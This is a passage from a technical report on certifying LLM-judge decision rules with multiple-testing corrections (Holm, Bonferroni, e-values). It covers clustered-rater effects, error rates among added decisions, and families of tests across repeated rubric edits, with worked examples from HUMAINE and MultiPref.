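The higher levels still keep the probability of accepting any unsafe rule at or below δ. Suppose that m of the M rules are unsafe. By the union bound, the probability that any of them has a p-value of δ/m or less is at most δ. If none does, the first unsafe rule that the search reaches has a p-value above δ/m. The search has removed only safe rules by then, so at least m rules remain and the level is at most δ/m. The unsafe rule therefore fails, and the search ends. This argument holds however strongly the tests depend on each other, and it lets the data determine the order of testing, which fixed-sequence testing does not allow.

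Holm's procedure improves most on Bonferroni when many candidates pass easily. In Holm's example of ten hypotheses, four were clearly false, two were moderately false and four were true. Bonferroni rejected both moderately false hypotheses with probability 44%, and Holm's procedure rejected both with probability 57%.

HUMAINE is an extreme case of this kind. Six of the seven rules have p-values below 10⁻²⁰, so E.25 comes last and is tested at the full 0.05 level. It passes with a p-value of 0.0397. Every library then selects E.25, which raises evaluation coverage to 87.8%, a gain of 7 to 22 percentage points depending on the library. The data, tolerance and family-wise error rate are unchanged. E.25 passed narrowly, with 404 calibration errors when at most 406 were allowed. Bonferroni would have allowed about 390. On the evaluation data, its error rate was 1.9%, which is within the limit.

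The choice of correction made no difference under stricter requirements. When picks on ties counted as errors, both corrections selected E.75, with 37.4% coverage. When the original limit had to hold in each of six groups defined by country and age, which takes 42 tests, both selected E.50. When both requirements applied together, no rule passed.

### What a pass allows the user to claim

Pan and colleagues caution that passing Holm's procedure is a test decision, not an error bound. As with fixed-sequence testing, the user may claim only the tolerance fixed in advance, here 2.5%. The user may not claim the Clopper–Pearson bound at the level of the test, which is 2.49% for E.25. Holm noted that his procedure cannot produce smaller confidence sets than Bonferroni's.

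For a very accurate rule, this restriction loses information. Brannath, Kluge and Scharpenberg (2024), in *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals for graphical test procedures*, point out that bounds compatible with Holm's procedure can stay at the edge of the tested hypothesis however strong the evidence. In the invented example, rule D failed, so the user can say only that rule A's error rate is within the tolerance, even if A made almost no errors. Brannath and colleagues construct bounds that always tighten as the evidence grows, but the resulting test differs slightly from the original.

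The restriction eases when every candidate passes. *Simultaneous confidence intervals that are compatible with closed testing in adaptive designs* describes this exception for a related class of procedures. All seven rules passed in HUMAINE, so a user of Holm's procedure may also report the Bonferroni bounds, such as 0.71% for E.50. If any rule were unsafe, the probability of all seven passing would be at most 5%, because at least one certificate would have to be false. If all were safe, the Bonferroni bounds would fail with a probability of at most 5%. For E.25, the best available claim is still 2.5%, because its Bonferroni bound is higher.

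### Records that share a rater

All these p-values require the comparisons to be independent. Petrova and colleagues let participants join several tournaments and return for later batches, so one person can supply several comparisons. If someone's overall verdicts often contradict their own criterion scores, errors will cluster in that person's records. Data sets in which many raters see the same prompt can have the same problem. When errors cluster, the exact binomial bound understates the uncertainty, as it does with the reworded quiz questions.

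The effective sample size is the number of independent records that would measure the error rate as precisely as the clustered ones do. If each rater supplies c records, and errors on two records from one rater have correlation ρ, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (c − 1) · ρ)

The denominator is called the design effect. The records are independent when ρ = 0, while at ρ = 1 each rater's records are either all correct or all wrong, so each rater counts as a single record.

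Suppose 100 raters supply 10 comparisons each, with ρ = 1/3. The design effect is 1 + 9/3 = 4, so the 1,000 records provide as much information as 250 independent ones. If a rule makes 12 errors in the 1,000 records, the binomial formula gives an upper bound of 1.9% at δ = 0.05, which is within a tolerance of 2.5%. The same error rate in 250 records means 3 errors and gives a bound of 3.1%, which exceeds the tolerance.

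A correction for multiple comparisons does not fix this. In the example, the p-value is 0.3% if we treat the records as independent and about 13% for 3 errors in 250. Bonferroni over seven rules requires a p-value of at most 0.7%, so the rule would pass with the wrong p-value of 0.3%. With the better value of 13%, it would fail even if it were the only rule tested. Bonferroni and Holm allow for dependence between tests, but they are valid only if each p-value is correct, and dependence between records makes the p-values too small.

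The released HUMAINE data do not identify participants, so Pan and colleagues could not measure the clustering. They assumed that the effective sample size was a fraction q of the actual one, reduced the counts to match, and repeated the selection. The table gives the evaluation coverage of the selected rules for two of the libraries.

| Assumed fraction q | Bonferroni, library with strict Pareto | Bonferroni, library with symmetric partial | Holm, library with strict Pareto | Holm, library with symmetric partial |
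|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 80.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| 0.75, 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.075 | 78.0% | 80.5% | 78.0% | 80.5% |
| 0.05 | 78.0% | 65.3% | 78.0% | 80.5% |
| 0.025 | 37.4% | 37.4% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

All four Bonferroni selections survive a design effect of up to about 16. Pan and colleagues calculated a break-even fraction for each rule, the smallest q at which the rule passes for that effective sample size and every larger one. It was 0.061 for the symmetric partial rule, 0.059 for the safety-protective rule, 0.053 for strict Pareto, 0.051 for E1.00, 0.030 for E.50 and 0.024 for E.75.

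E.25 is much more fragile. It fails under Holm at q = 0.75, and the same calculation shows that it fails after losing only about a tenth of the information. The extra coverage from Holm's procedure therefore requires almost completely independent data. Stricter requirements also left less room for dependence. When each of the six groups had to meet the limit under the original loss, the selected rule changed from E.50 to E.75 at q = 0.50, and no rule passed at q = 0.25 or below.

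The actual clustering may be mild. Petrova and colleagues report 119,890 judgements from 23,404 participants. At five judgements per comparison, that is about 24,000 comparisons, or just over one per participant. But the two releases in the audit contain 51,469 comparisons, and without identifiers we cannot count how many raters made them.

At q = 0.05, the library with the symmetric partial rule lost 15 points of coverage under Bonferroni because its next candidate was E.50. Adding strict Pareto to that library would have kept coverage at 78.0%. This would not have required a stricter correction, because the correction already covered all seven rules.

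Putting effective counts into a binomial formula is only an approximation, and Pan and colleagues call their analysis a hypothetical stress test. With rater identifiers, a user could keep one random comparison per rater, which makes the exact test valid again for the average rater but discards the other labels. In the example with 100 raters, this leaves 100 records, and a 2.5% tolerance requires at least 119 even without errors.

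### The error rate of newly accepted items

In the evaluation data, the symmetric partial rule decides every comparison that strict Pareto decides, plus 756 in which three criteria conflict with one. E.25 decides all of these and 2,222 more. The next table lists the additions separately, excluding overall ties. The third row comes from subtracting the published counts.

| Decisions | Number | Errors | Error rate |
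|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Pareto | 22,437 | 196 | 0.9% |
| Added by the symmetric partial rule | 723 | 28 | 3.9% |
| Added by E.25 beyond that | 2,002 | 263 | 13.1% |
| All decisions of E.25 | 25,162 | 487 | 1.9% |

The symmetric partial rule passes comfortably as a whole, with an error rate of 1.0%, but the decisions it adds contradict the participants more than four times as often as the original ones. The upper bound on the error rate for the added decisions alone is 5.7%, so they are not certified at 2.5%. E.25 adds seven points of coverage to the symmetric partial rule, and these further decisions have an error rate of 13%, even though the pooled rate is 1.9%.

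Strict Pareto uses less than half of the permitted 2.5%, which leaves room for a small number of much riskier decisions to go unnoticed, just as a low error rate in an easy group can mask a high one in a hard group. Lowering a judge's confidence threshold has the same effect. In the invented quiz example, lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the pooled error rate from 3% to 5%, but 18 of the 200 added verdicts (9%) were wrong.

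The error rate also differed by the kind of conflict. The safety-protective rule adds only those three-against-one conflicts in which the opposing criterion is not trust, ethics and safety. By subtraction, 14 of its 498 added decisions (2.8%) were errors, compared with 14 of the 225 decisions (6.2%) that only the symmetric partial rule makes. These counts are small, but they suggest that participants gave trust, ethics and safety more weight when it stood alone against the other criteria.

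Pan and colleagues found a larger gap on MultiPref, where they inferred each rater's weights from up to four of that rater's earlier choices. Using these weights added 110 decisions to those made under strict Pareto. Of the 106 added decisions with an overall winner, 16 (15.1%) were wrong, while the pooled error rate was 1.2%.

A user can find such a gap before deployment by counting errors among the added items in the calibration data. The items that E.25 adds to the symmetric partial rule had 205 errors in 1,481 decisions, or 13.8%. If the added items must meet the tolerance on their own, they need a separate test and enough labels to pass it.

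### What counts as one family

A family is a set of tests that share one failure probability δ. Pan and colleagues use four families, one for each combination of loss and type of limit (pooled or in every group), and give each family its own 5%. A user who fixes one requirement in advance has at most a 5% chance of a false certificate, but for a user who relies on certificates from all four families, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

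The question becomes harder when the grader keeps changing. To improve a language model that grades students' answers, *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly edits the model's rubric, the written scoring instructions. It treats a score as a series of decisions at boundaries, such as whether an answer deserves more than 3 points. An edit takes effect only if the evidence supports the claims that it corrects at least 80% of the wrong decisions at its target boundary and makes at most 8% of the right ones wrong at each boundary under test. These claims concern changes between versions, so they do not limit the grader's overall error rate.

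Each claim needs its own Clopper–Pearson bound, and a Bonferroni correction divides δ among the bounds for one edit. With three boundaries and δ = 0.05, each of the four bounds gets 0.0125. Even if the edit corrects every wrong decision and spoils no right ones, certification requires at least 53 initially right decisions at each boundary and 20 initially wrong ones at the target.

That certificate covers a single edit. Pu and colleagues state that a joint claim across several rounds of editing requires dividing δ further. For five rounds, each bound gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the minimums rise to 72 and 27. Without this division, the probability of at least one false certificate in five rounds can reach about 23%. The method also requires fresh labelled answers in each round, because earlier results influence which edit comes next. Fresh answers keep each certificate valid, but the chance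 of at least one failure still grows with the number of rounds.

The family of tests to correct for depends on the claim. If every version of the grader goes into use, the user needs all the certificates to hold simultaneously. If only the final version matters, the user can experiment freely and then test that version once on unused labels at the full δ.

When nobody knows how many certifications will follow, the user can divide δ into shares whose sum never exceeds δ. One schedule gives the t-th certification δ/(t(t + 1)). With δ = 0.05, the shares are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and they sum to 5% over an unlimited series. Suppose a company uses this schedule to recertify a judge every month at a tolerance of 5%. The first certificate requires at least 72 error-free verdicts and the twelfth requires 157. If the company had planned exactly twelve certifications, equal shares would require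 107 each time. Halving the share every month is also valid but requires 221 for the twelfth certificate.

A related problem arises when a judge fails its test, because the user will often collect more labels and test again on the old and new data together. *Asymptotic online FWER control for dependent test statistics (2024)* lists such retests as one reason why tests run over time may depend on each other. The union bound still covers these retests if the user plans the sample sizes in advance and gives each test its own share of δ.

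With e-values, a user can test one judge repeatedly without dividing δ among the tests. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. By Markov's inequality, it then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05, a user can therefore reject the hypothesis that a judge is unsafe when the e-value reaches 20.

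For a tolerance of 10%, a user could start at 1, multiply by 0.95/0.90 for each right verdict, and halve the number for each wrong one. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is

0.9 × (0.95/0.90) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1

and it is lower for a worse judge. Such a running product is an e-process, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 for an unsafe judge is at most 5%. The user may check it after every new label and stop as soon as it gets there. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, extend this protection to several hypotheses at once, including a version of Holm's procedure. Their method also lets the user choose the error level after seeing the data, although the guarantee then holds only in an average sense.

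With this freedom, the judge in the example needs 56 right verdicts in a row for the running product to reach 20, while a single exact test needs 29. Hartog and Lei acknowledge that e-values can be much less powerful than the best p-values when the sample size is fixed. The running product also assumes independent verdicts, so clustered raters would undermine it as they do the binomial test. Hartog and Lei's method assumes a fixed set of hypotheses, so it does not by itself cover an open-ended series of new rubrics, each of which still needs its own share of δ.
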